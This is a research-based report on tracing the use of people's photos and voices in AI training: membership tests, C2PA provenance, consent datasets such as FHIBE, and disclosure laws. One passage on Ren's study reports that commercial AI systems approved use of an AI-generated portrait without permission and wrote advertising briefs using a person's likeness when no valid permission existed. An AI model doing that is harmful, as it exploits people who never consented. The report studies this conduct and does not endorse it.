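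*Hearing the Whispers* applies a similar idea to fine-tuned speech models. The tester gives the model a recording and its transcript, asks it to repeat the words in the same voice, and measures how closely the output matches the recording. To find out whether the developer used any of a person's recordings, the tester compares voice embeddings. With three recordings of each speaker, this test detected 85% of the speakers used to fine-tune the CosyVoice2 model, at a false-positive rate of 1%. With seven to nine recordings, it detected about 95%.

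Finding out whether the developer used one particular recording was much harder. The detection rate was 28%, and the tester had to fine-tune a copy of the same base model for comparison. If the chance of use was 1% before testing, a positive result would raise it to about 46% for the test with the 85% detection rate and about 22% for the one with the 28% rate.

Most people would appear in general training data, where each recording has much less influence. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models that generate sound or music, using measurements from inside the models. The table gives the paper's best single-clip results for three of these models, along with the image and speech results. Guessing would detect 1%.

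| Model | What the test looked for | Access required | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice2, 0.5 billion parameters | Any recordings of a speaker, in 5,000 fine-tuning recordings | Finished speech | 85% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | One of 100 fine-tuning photographs | Finished pictures | 74% |
| CosyVoice2 | One of the 5,000 recordings | Finished speech and a copy of the base model | 28% |
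| TANGO, 866 million parameters | One of 46,000 clips | Inside the model | 17% |
| AudioLDM2, 1.5 billion parameters | One clip from 29,500 hours | Inside the model | 3.5% |
| AudioGen, 285 million parameters | One clip from 4,000 hours | Inside the model | 1.4% |

The tests are improving. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) reports up to three times the detection rate of earlier methods at 1% false positives, on image collections that include celebrity faces. Its test can work with two queries, but it requires a measure of how well the model removes noise from a given picture, which a website that returns only finished pictures doesn't provide.

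Developers can also make detection harder. *Hearing the Whispers* reports that detection fell below 2% when CosyVoice2 was fine-tuned with differential privacy, which limits how much any one recording can affect the model. This method usually reduces the quality of the speech. It protects speakers' privacy, but it could also let a developer use someone's recordings without permission and leave almost no detectable evidence.

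### Tests that detect the wrong difference

A membership test can appear to work because the files used in training differ from the unused ones in some other way. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) studied models that take audio as input and respond in text. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, a membership test ranked used recordings above unused ones 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But a simple classifier that never queried the model reached 99.8% from features of the sound, and 100% from facts such as each file's size and length. The membership test could have been detecting those differences between the two parts of LibriSpeech. On two collections whose parts matched closely, the membership tests scored between 49% and 52%.

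The cousin would face this problem when choosing her unused pictures. She could safely use photographs from last month, since the developer finished training before she took them. But they would come from newer phones and show newer clothes, so a test might detect when a picture was taken instead of whether it was in the training data.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that ordinary membership tests can't prove a developer used a particular picture. Such proof would require knowing the test's false-positive rate, which depends on how the model would have scored the picture if the developer had left it out. The only direct way to find out is to retrain the model many times without it, which no outsider can do with a commercial system. Their conclusion seems right for closed models, though a test result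 may still justify further investigation.

The choice of comparison also matters when someone looks for copies in a model's output. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, generated pictures from the captions of training images and checked whether each result was unusually close to the original. When they ranked the original against random images, the test wrongly reported copying for 596 of 2,365 control images (25%), because a picture generated from a caption such as "couple dancing at a barn wedding" will look more like the photograph with that caption than like a random one. They then compared each image's similarity to its generated pictures with the similarity between other images, which the model had not memorized, and pictures generated from their own captions. This version confirmed copying for 36 of 61 images from a memorization benchmark and almost never reported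 it for the controls.

Checking a model's output for copies can miss nearly all of its training set. Majhi and Bagchi trained a small model on 1,000 pictures, and only two of the 500 pictures it generated were copies.

### Pooling evidence from many recordings

Someone with a large collection can combine many weak signals in a dataset-level test. Proboszcz and colleagues gather recordings that the developer may have used and an equal number of similar ones that it did not use. They run several membership tests on every recording, reduce the results to one score each, and compare the two averages:

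$$t=\frac{\bar{s}_P-\bar{s}_U}{\sqrt{(v_P+v_U)/n}},$$

where $\bar{s}_P$ and $\bar{s}_U$ are the average scores of the suspected and unused recordings, $v_P$ and $v_U$ are the variances of the scores, and each group has $n$ recordings. They count the result as positive if chance alone would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time, which for large groups means that $t$ exceeds about 2.33.

Suppose recordings used in training score a fifth of a standard deviation higher on average than unused ones. That difference is far too small to show whether any single recording was used. With 270 recordings in each group, the test would detect the difference about half the time, and with 600 in each, nearly nine times in ten.

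In the experiments, TANGO needed only 20 clips. AudioLDM2 and the music model FIGARO needed about 300 samples each, and AudioGen needed about 900, or two and a half hours of audio at ten seconds a clip. The best man's toast is far too short for that, but Rogers has more than enough material. These models mostly produce music and sound effects, so the numbers are only a rough guide for voices.

Rogers would also need a similar amount of speech that Nvidia could not have used. Unaired recordings are a flawed comparison because a station usually broadcasts the better takes. Zhang and colleagues raise the same objection to comparing a published article with its unpublished drafts. Adding recordings doesn't solve this problem, because a larger sample makes the test more sensitive to every difference between the groups, including those unrelated to training. Proboszcz and colleagues recommend that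 developers set aside part of their data, never train on it, and let auditors use it for comparison. That would help a great deal, but it depends on the developer's cooperation.

### Marks planted before publication

People who plan ahead can avoid the comparison problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a randomly chosen mark to material before publishing it, such as a meaningless string of characters hidden in a news page. A photographer could similarly prepare 1,000 versions of a picture, each with a different faint pattern. She publishes one at random, keeps the others private, and later scores the model on all of them. If the developer never used the picture, the published version has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first. If she counts any of the top $k$ places among $N$ versions as a positive result, the false-positive rate is at most $k/N$, however the developer trained the model.

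Majhi and Bagchi mention a simpler method in which the owner prepares two marked copies and publishes one at random. If a photographer did this with 100 pictures, the probability of the model favoring the published copy 65 or more times by chance would be about 0.2%. *VICTOR* (2025) uses a related method for video. The owner alters some videos before publishing them, then compares a model's responses to the altered and original versions. This method applies to models that recognize what is in a video, not to models that generate video.

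These methods work only if the mark survives processing. A developer may crop, shrink and compress a picture before training, which could easily erase a faint pattern. Hidden text can disappear too, because a dataset like CommonPool keeps little of the page around an image. For audio, Kato notes that a watermark in the sound itself survives conversion between file formats better than attached information does. The watermark may still not leave a measurable trace in a model trained on the recording.

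The mark must also appear often enough to affect the model. Zhang and colleagues cite research that detected a text watermark when only 5% of the training text contained it. Five percent of LLaDA-Image's training set would be 11 million pictures, far more than any wedding photographer has. If a mark disappears or is too rare, the test will miss the use, but this won't lead to a false accusation against the developer.

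Planted marks suit broadcasters, photographers and voice actors who control their own releases. They can't help with material already online. The cousin can't mark pictures that other people publish, and the photographer's mark would show that the developer used that picture, but not whether it used others of the cousin.

### Voice actors who sound alike

A person who hears an AI voice like their own may want to use voice-matching software as evidence. Kato's July 2026 study of Japanese voice actors gives reason for caution. Kato cut about 63 hours of speech by 1,168 actors into 56,568 short segments. For each segment, the software had to find the actor whose other segments sounded most similar. The best combination of encoders and scoring methods chose the wrong actor 2.6% of the time. When the matching segments had to come from a different recording, as they would in most disputes, the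 error rate rose to 13%.

Trained voices resemble one another, which is part of the difficulty. Each actor also performs in many styles, so an actor's narration demo may sound quite unlike the same actor's cartoon villain. Better scoring methods reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

An encoder trained on suitable speech, in this case from Japanese voice actors, helped much more. It misidentified 2.1% of women's segments and 2.9% of men's, compared with 24.5% and 6.3% for the general English encoder. It also did better on clones. With one cloning system, a stricter threshold cut the English encoder's matches to the wrong actor from 19% to 0.3%, but it also cut the share of clones matched to the right actor from 68% to 14%. At a similarly strict threshold, the voice-actor encoder matched 57% to the right actor, with almost no wrong matches.

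At the usual threshold, the voice-actor encoder still wrongly matched 14% to 18% of clones of people who were not on Kato's list to a listed actor. It also wrongly matched 17.5% of those people's real recordings, so cloning was not the cause. Kato also generated 60 voices from written descriptions, without imitating any speaker, and 12% of them matched a real actor. These matches may well be coincidences, although Kato could not rule out that the voice generator had been trained on some of the actors.

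The better encoder was trained on roughly 6.95 million visual-novel clips that circulate without the actors' consent, so the most effective tool for protecting these actors depends on a practice that many of them oppose. Kato also cloned up to 120 listed actors in each experiment, and 65 others, without asking them, but kept the clones private, published only overall rates and acknowledged the tension. Kato recommends training such encoders on recordings from consenting actors, but found no available encoder trained this way.

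A close imitation of someone's voice is very weak evidence that a developer trained a model on that voice, because a speech model can imitate people it never trained on, as Kim and colleagues' retrained VoiceBox did. In David Greene's case against Google, even a perfect software match between his voice and the NotebookLM host's would not show whether the company had used his broadcasts.

### Suspicion, records and findings

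*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) treats training data documentation, memorization, attribution and the detection of AI output as separate questions. People in legal disputes easily confuse them. Zhang and colleagues mention authors who sued OpenAI and cited ChatGPT's ability to summarize their books, though ChatGPT could have learned about the books from Wikipedia.

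| Evidence | Other possible explanations | What it could reasonably support |
|---|---|---|
| An output resembles the person | A reference input, a similar person or chance | Suspicion |
| A positive test on one file, with a closed model | A poor comparison group or a similar file in the training set | Suspicion, or a demand for records if use was already likely |
| A positive test on a large, well-matched collection | A hidden difference between the two groups | A demand for records |
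| A planted mark, chosen at random | Luck, at a known rate | A finding that the developer used that file or a copy of it |
| A near-exact copy, produced without a reference input | Very few, if the original is distinctive | A finding that the developer used that picture or recording |
| The developer's own records | Errors or missing entries | A finding |

A judge should need less certainty to order a search of a company's records than to find that the company used someone's recordings, because a mistaken order does less harm. Nvidia would lose some staff time if it were wrongly ordered to search its files for Rogers's broadcasts, but it could owe damages or have to destroy a model if the judge wrongly found that it had used them. A 50% chance that Nvidia used the broadcasts seems ample reason to order a search, and even 9% might be enough if the search is cheap and a neutral expert can do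 it confidentially.

An ordinary civil case usually requires proof that the claim is more likely true than not. A 50% chance falls just short of that, and for a closed model the error rates used to calculate it are also uncertain. The developer's records would usually give a clearer answer than any of these tests, if the developer kept them and must disclose them.

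## Recording origin and permission from capture to model

A developer's records can show that it trained on a picture, but they rarely show whether the person in the picture agreed, because the developer can record only what came with the file. Suppose a wedding photographer takes a portrait of the bride's cousin, who says the studio may put it on its website but nobody may train AI on it. A developer can respect her terms only if they are attached to the portrait, or can be looked up, when the developer downloads it.

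### How a signed record is attached

The C2PA standard, known to the public as Content Credentials, attaches a manifest to each file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the manifest as a set of signed statements about the file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to produce these manifests.

When the photographer takes the portrait, her camera computes a hash, $h = H(x)$, from the protected part of the file, $x$. It puts $h$ into a claim $c$, together with hashes of statements such as the time of capture, and signs the claim with a secret key $k$:

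$$s = \text{Sign}_k(c).$$

Anyone who receives a file $x'$ can check the signature against the camera's public certificate and then test whether $H(x') = h$. Changing a single pixel almost certainly changes the hash. A forger who replaced the hash in the claim would invalidate the signature, and could not make a new signature without the camera's private key. If the photographer crops the portrait in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a second manifest that refers to the camera's.

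A "no training" statement is one more signed statement in the manifest. The usual version has separate entries for data mining, training generative models, training other AI models, and giving the file to a trained model as input. Each can be marked as allowed, not allowed or constrained. The last entry would cover using the cousin's portrait as a reference input, a use that the IETF's draft vocabulary leaves out.

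Photographers without a signing camera can add a record later. *Adobe Content Credentials check-in* (2024) describes a web app, then in private testing, that labels a picture with a person's name and a request to AI companies. The app confirmed users' social media accounts by having them log in, but it could not check whether they owned the picture. Even proof of ownership would not have shown what the person pictured wanted.

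### What the signature proves

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the protected statements since the signer made them. It cannot reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that the scene is true, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out. It also does not show whether the person pictured consented. The glossary in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) defines authentic media as media that a device captured from real scenes, people, places or objects, so a photograph taken through someone's bedroom window without consent would count as authentic.

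The same limit applies to the permission statement. If the photographer signs it, the signature connects the statement to her, not to the cousin. To show the cousin's decision, the record would need the cousin's signature or a link to a release she had signed, and the developer would need a way to confirm that the signature was hers.

Even the narrower guarantees are less solid than they sound. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, carried out the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They found no fault with the underlying cryptography but concluded that the specifications failed to meet their own security goals. Some of their examples are alarming:

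- A photographer used a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one of Adobe's checking tools still reported the signature as valid, while another tool reported it as invalid.
- The researchers changed the location in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro without invalidating the signature, because the camera had left the location outside the protected part of the file. The standard allows this so that people can remove private details later.
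- A file from an Arizona government pilot passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed it.

They also found that someone could replace the trusted timestamp without detection. A developer may need to know which of two statements about permission came later. If the cousin allowed training in January and refused it in June, a false date could reverse the order. Expiring certificates are also a problem, since CommonPool's curators used web snapshots up to nine years old. Golaszewski and colleagues say that the Pixel and a January 2026 version of the specifications incorporate some of their suggestions, but the April version addressed none of their concerns.

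### The portrait's route into a model

The table traces the cousin's portrait along a route like the one into CommonPool. In this example, the camera and editing program support C2PA, and the photographer correctly recorded the cousin's refusal.

| Step | What happens to the picture | What happens to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The camera saves and signs it | The manifest gives its origin |
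| Editing | The photographer crops it and adds the refusal | A second manifest refers to the first |
| Upload | The website shrinks and re-saves it | The manifest usually disappears |
| Crawling | An archive copies the page that displays it | The archive has the page's text and the picture's address |
| Dataset entry | The curator lists the address and caption | The list has no column for permission |
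| Download | A script fetches it and blurs the face | Any surviving hash no longer matches |
| Training | Software turns it into numbers and adjusts the model | The parameters have no place for a manifest |
| Output | The model generates a new picture | The company may attach a new manifest that says AI made it |

Blurring the picture during download protects the cousin's privacy but changes the file, so a manifest still attached at that point would no longer match. A developer could read the permission statement before blurring and save it in its own database. CommonPool's table has no field for this, though adding one would take little work compared with downloading billions of images.

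At the last step, the new manifest could accurately identify the generator and the date, and it might also list a photograph the user supplied. It would not list the millions of pictures used to train the model, so the cousin could not learn from even a perfect record of the output whether her portrait was among them.

### Recovering a lost record

A watermark can help when the manifest is lost. The photographer's software encodes an identification number in small changes to the pixels, and a copy of the manifest goes into an online database under that number. If a website later removes the manifest, a developer's software can read the number from the pixels and look up the copy. A watermark holds much less information than a manifest, but it can survive a screenshot or re-saving.

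Fingerprinting does the same job without altering the picture. Software summarizes the portrait's appearance in a short code that stays similar after resizing, then searches the database for a near match. This could work for old pictures without watermarks, but it can confuse similar photographs. A photographer might take a dozen nearly identical shots of the dance floor, showing guests who had given different answers about permission.

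Both methods depend on somebody running the database for many years and on developers consulting it. If the cousin changes her mind, the studio can update the online record, and the change will apply to every copy that leads back to it. This is one advantage over a manifest stored only in the file, which the studio can't update in copies on other people's computers.

When a watermark and a manifest conflict, the developer has a reason to investigate. Ren cites research in which a picture's pixels carried an AI watermark but its valid manifest did not mention that AI had made it. When both are missing, the developer learns nothing. As *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains, a missing record would be suspicious only if nearly all media normally carried one. A missing permission statement is equally uninformative. If a developer treats it as consent, everyone who strips the metadata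 is rewarded. Treating it as refusal amounts to an opt-in policy, and the developer would have to discard most of the web.

### What platforms do with the records

Most tests of platforms have used AI-generated media, because companies have promised to label it. In 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. None preserved the credentials or let users see them, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video wasn't real, and users had to open a description to see it. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the platforms, sit on the steering committee of the coalition behind the Content Credentials standard.

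In October 2025, the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which labeled 169 of them correctly (*Tech platforms fail to label AI content*). It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items (*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*). *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), by IPTC, the press standards body that maintains a common format for photo metadata, explains part of the variation in labeling. OpenAI and Google put their AI labels in a C2PA manifest, while Meta AI uses the older IPTC format, and few platforms check for both.

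| Platform | Share of AI items labeled, March 2026 | Which records it appears to recognize |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA, but not the IPTC tag |
| Pinterest | 67% | The IPTC tag and OpenAI's C2PA records, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | OpenAI's C2PA records, but not the IPTC tag |
| TikTok | About a third | Not the IPTC tag |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | The IPTC tag, but not C2PA |

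These percentages measure on-screen labels, not whether the metadata survives. A platform could read a manifest, show a label and then delete the manifest, or it could keep the manifest and show no label. The Post's test is therefore better evidence about the cousin's refusal. The test did not include a "no training" statement, but such a statement is stored in the same manifest, so a platform that removes the manifest also removes the statement.

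Platforms were removing rights information from images before generative AI. IPTC's *Many social media sites still remove image rights information from photos* reported that ten of the 15 sites tested removed at least some metadata from downloaded pictures. Platforms have a decent reason to remove some of it, since photo metadata can contain a person's exact location, but they could delete the coordinates and keep a permission statement. The problem is harder to solve when a platform preserves the manifest but gives some users a copy without it. In The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, a reporter found credentials on a video from OpenAI's Sora, but a copy saved with an ordinary right-click had none.

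### FHIBE, a dataset built on consent

For its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), Sony AI asked people for permission before collecting their pictures and kept the signed consent forms in a separate, secure system. The pictures carry no names, and the researchers removed the camera metadata. An anonymous number links each person's pictures, so Sony can act on a withdrawal of consent without attaching a form to every file.

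*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 10,318 images of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and areas. Companies that recruit online workers found the participants, who each submitted up to ten pictures, including old ones. Everyone recognizable in the final images had to give signed consent, including the 417 people who appeared beside a main participant. The researchers used an image generator to paint over bystanders and private details such as license plates, then checked each picture by hand. This editing affected about 10% of the images and made no significant difference in tests of four common computer-vision tasks.

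Participants had to be paid at least the local minimum wage for their time, and the median payment was 12 times that. The consent form explained that the pictures would be public and named risks such as deepfakes and catfishing (using someone's picture to pose as them). Recruiters could not reward participants for bringing in others or help them through the consent form, because Sony did not want anyone to feel rushed.

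A participant can withdraw at any time and keep the payment. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, describe a 30-day process in which Sony removes the pictures, publishes a new version and emails everyone who downloaded the old one, asking them to delete it. Sony can contact them because users must register, whereas nobody knows who holds most copies of CommonPool. The consent form states that withdrawal does not affect publications, software or other technology already derived from the pictures.

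FHIBE's participants did not agree to general AI training. Sony's terms let people use the pictures to test systems for unequal performance and to train methods that detect or reduce bias, but not to train other AI. Residents of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington could not take part. Hutiri and Hoag don't explain why, but Illinois and Texas have strict biometric laws, and the exclusion suggests that Sony saw a legal risk there even with signed consent.

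Consent forms were also not always reliable. Xiang and colleagues discarded 5,855 of the 28,703 collected images over problems with consent or copyright forms. They later removed another 3,848 because the person who submitted the picture might not have been the person in it. Some pictures had matches elsewhere on the web. In a closer check of 400 of the remaining participants, a specialist found 14 whose pictures appeared online. The researchers suspect that higher payments for hard-to-recruit groups encouraged fraud. A live check like Alania-2's would make such fraud harder, though it would be less useful for photographs taken years earlier.

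### Whether FHIBE's method could scale

The images cost about $308,500 to collect, or $10.75 each. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform added about $450,000. The researchers published only 36% of the images, so the total comes to about $74 per published image, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers.

At FHIBE's cost of $10.75 per image, the 220 million samples behind LLaDA-Image would cost nearly $2.4 billion. The comparison is unfair because many of those samples show no people, and a generator does not need FHIBE's detailed labels of body parts, poses and hair. If a tenth of the samples show people and the developer applies FHIBE's method only to those, the cost falls to about $237 million. A different dataset, which had no human subjects, cost $1.08 per image.

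A few very large companies could afford this, but a university or small developer could not. Recruiting enough people might be harder than funding the work. FHIBE averaged about six images per main participant. At that rate, 22 million images would require more than 3.5 million people, roughly 1,900 times as many as took part in FHIBE. If 1% of them withdrew each year, the company would receive about 35,000 requests annually, each of which could affect models it had already trained.

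The pictures would also be less varied. FHIBE scored 70 on a measure of visual diversity, compared with 86 to 151 for three collections gathered without consent. People photographed for a dataset tend to stand in the middle of the picture and face the camera. Two earlier consent-based collections scored only 29 and 42, so careful instructions help. A generator trained only on such pictures might still struggle with crowded scenes, such as a busy dance floor.

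Xiang and colleagues say that ethical collection at the scale of AI training needs more research, but the method already looks practical for fine-tuning. A company that needs 10,000 portraits to improve how its model draws faces would pay about $108,000 at FHIBE's rate, plus fixed costs.

### Permission that can change

FHIBE's withdrawal process is an example of what Ren calls continuing governance, in which a person's permission stays attached to later uses and they can narrow or end it. The study of five commercial AI systems described earlier tested three of the five controls Ren proposes.

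| Control | What it requires | Result when the prompt stated the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Check each use against the permitted purpose, channel and period | 0 of 60 out-of-scope requests approved |
| Provenance | Trace the file's origin without treating it as permission | 13 wrongful approvals, all for an AI-generated portrait |
| Attribution | Tell later users that AI was involved and who holds the rights | Not tested |
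| Settlement | Record each use and match it to the agreed payment | Not tested |
| Revocation | Let the person narrow or end permission, with a defined effect | 0 of 60 withdrawn permissions approved |

In the revocation test, the record listed Ren's permission as granted on October 1 and withdrawn on November 10. All the systems rejected requests made after the withdrawal. They also approved all 60 requests that had a valid license, so they were not refusing everything. Each combination of system, picture and purpose ran three times, so the runs were not independent. Even if they had been, zero failures in 60 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%.

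The systems did worse when they had no rule and the prompt only asked for an advertising brief. In 12 of 75 runs without valid permission, they wrote the brief. ChatGPT wrote nine of these, each with a warning that the license did not cover the use, but an advertiser could still use the brief. None of the 12 runs involved a refusal or withdrawal of permission. In a separate test that added an origin record, one system wrote a brief despite a refusal of permission in one of 30 runs.

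All of the study's 1,014 runs used Ren's own face. The permission records were lines of text in the prompt, so no system had to find a manifest, check a signature or notice that an online record had changed. None of the systems generated a picture or trained on one. The results are encouraging for the fairly easy task of following an up-to-date record given in the prompt. The cousin's problem begins earlier, because the website removed her record before any such system could read it.

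The "defined effect" of withdrawing consent is harder to specify for training. The consent form should state whether the developer will only leave the portrait out of its next model or also do something about the current one.

### What training-data disclosures tell an individual

If a file carries no record of permission, public disclosure of training data might at least help people work out where to look. Two laws now require some disclosure. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a summary of the data behind generative AI systems offered in the state. The EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary using an official template since August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027.

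| Information | California's AB 2013 | EU summary |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped websites | Sources or owners, described at a high level | The top 10% of domains by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies |
| Public datasets | Covered by the high-level summary | Large ones by name |
| Purchased or licensed data | Whether the developer used any | Whether the developer licensed data from rightsholders, and general information about other private datasets |
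| Personal information | Whether the datasets include any | Whether the provider used data from its own users |
| Individual pictures or people | Not required | Not required |

The EU version is more useful to the cousin. If a summary names a public dataset such as CommonPool, she can search that dataset for the studio's web address. If the summary lists the studio's domain, she knows the developer collected something from the site, though perhaps not her portrait. But a small studio could easily fall outside the top 10%, and a picture the developer bought from a broker would not appear under the studio's name.

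California's law lets companies describe their training data in general terms. The statements that OpenAI and Anthropic posted under it list broad categories, such as public web pages, material from other companies and data from users. A person can learn from them that the training data includes personal information, but not whether any of it is theirs.

Developers have some reason to resist more detail. xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued. A full list of web addresses could help competitors copy a dataset. It could also help strangers find the private pictures in it, as happened with LAION's search tool. Neither law requires developers to offer a private lookup service, but one would avoid much of both problems. The cousin could submit a web address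 or a copy of her portrait, and the developer would tell her whether its records contained a match.

Even unusually detailed documentation of a dataset's sources can omit whether the people pictured consented. Wei, Cen and colleagues (2025) present *MICo-150K*, a dataset for teaching models to combine several pictures into one, and name their sources in far more detail than California requires. They started with collections that included 144,000 photographs of 5,403 celebrities. They discuss the license for every source but do not mention asking anyone pictured for permission. One source is a set of 6,000 headshots from the stock agency iStockPhoto, which a Hugging Face user had posted under a Creative Commons license. The posting does not establish that the agency or the people in the headshots agreed to that license. Similarly, Modrzejewski and colleagues caution that an agreement between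 a music company and an AI company does not show that the musicians consented.

### Synthetic faces and the people behind them

Developers could avoid these records altogether by training on synthetic faces, since there is no real person to ask for permission. They can also balance ages and ethnic groups by choosing which faces to generate. The best synthetic faces already match scraped ones for training face recognition, but Borsukiewicz and colleagues reviewed 25 synthetic datasets and found that the two most accurate were not publicly available. Training on the best public one gave 93.52% accuracy, about a percentage point below the scraped CASIA-WebFace dataset.

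However, most generators learned what faces look like from photographs of real people. Arc2Face, the portrait generator in the experiment on removing faces, was trained on pictures from WebFace42M, a scraped collection that its creators no longer distribute. The generator behind DCFace, another synthetic dataset, was trained on CASIA-WebFace, which has also been withdrawn. Replacing those collections with a generator's output removes the original faces from the next training set, but the people in them still never agreed to the use of their pictures. FHIBE has this problem to a small degree, because the tool that painted over its bystanders was a version of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on scraped pictures.

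Some synthetic pictures also depict real people on purpose. Wei and colleagues used Google's image generator to place people from their source portraits into new scenes. They compared each generated face with the original, kept the picture only if the two were similar enough, and fine-tuned five models on such images. As in Ren's test, an "AI-generated" label could be accurate without showing that the person agreed. Ren notes that New York's advertising law avoids this confusion by defining a "synthetic performer" as a digital human who is not recognizable as an identifiable real person.

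Borsukiewicz and colleagues list ethical sourcing as a separate requirement. Under this requirement, a generator should use either no real pictures or only pictures from people who agreed, and its invented faces should not closely resemble anyone in its training data. Computer graphics come closest to meeting the first condition. DigiFace-1M, for example, contains 1.22 million rendered images of 110,000 invented people. Borsukiewicz and colleagues cite a cost of about $7,200 per 100,000 rendered images, which they consider expensive. That is about 7 cents per image, less than a hundredth of FHIBE's collection cost per image. The face models still start from scans of real people, but the group is small enough for a developer to ask them for permission. Rendered faces often look artificial. One newer dataset uses a diffusion model to make them more realistic, which raises the question of whose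 photographs trained that model.

A more promising approach would be to collect photographs from several thousand willing people, train a face generator on those alone, and use its output to train larger models. This would need far fewer consent forms than photographing millions of people. But each form would have to cover the generator, the faces it produces and the models trained on those faces, and state what happens to all three if someone withdraws.
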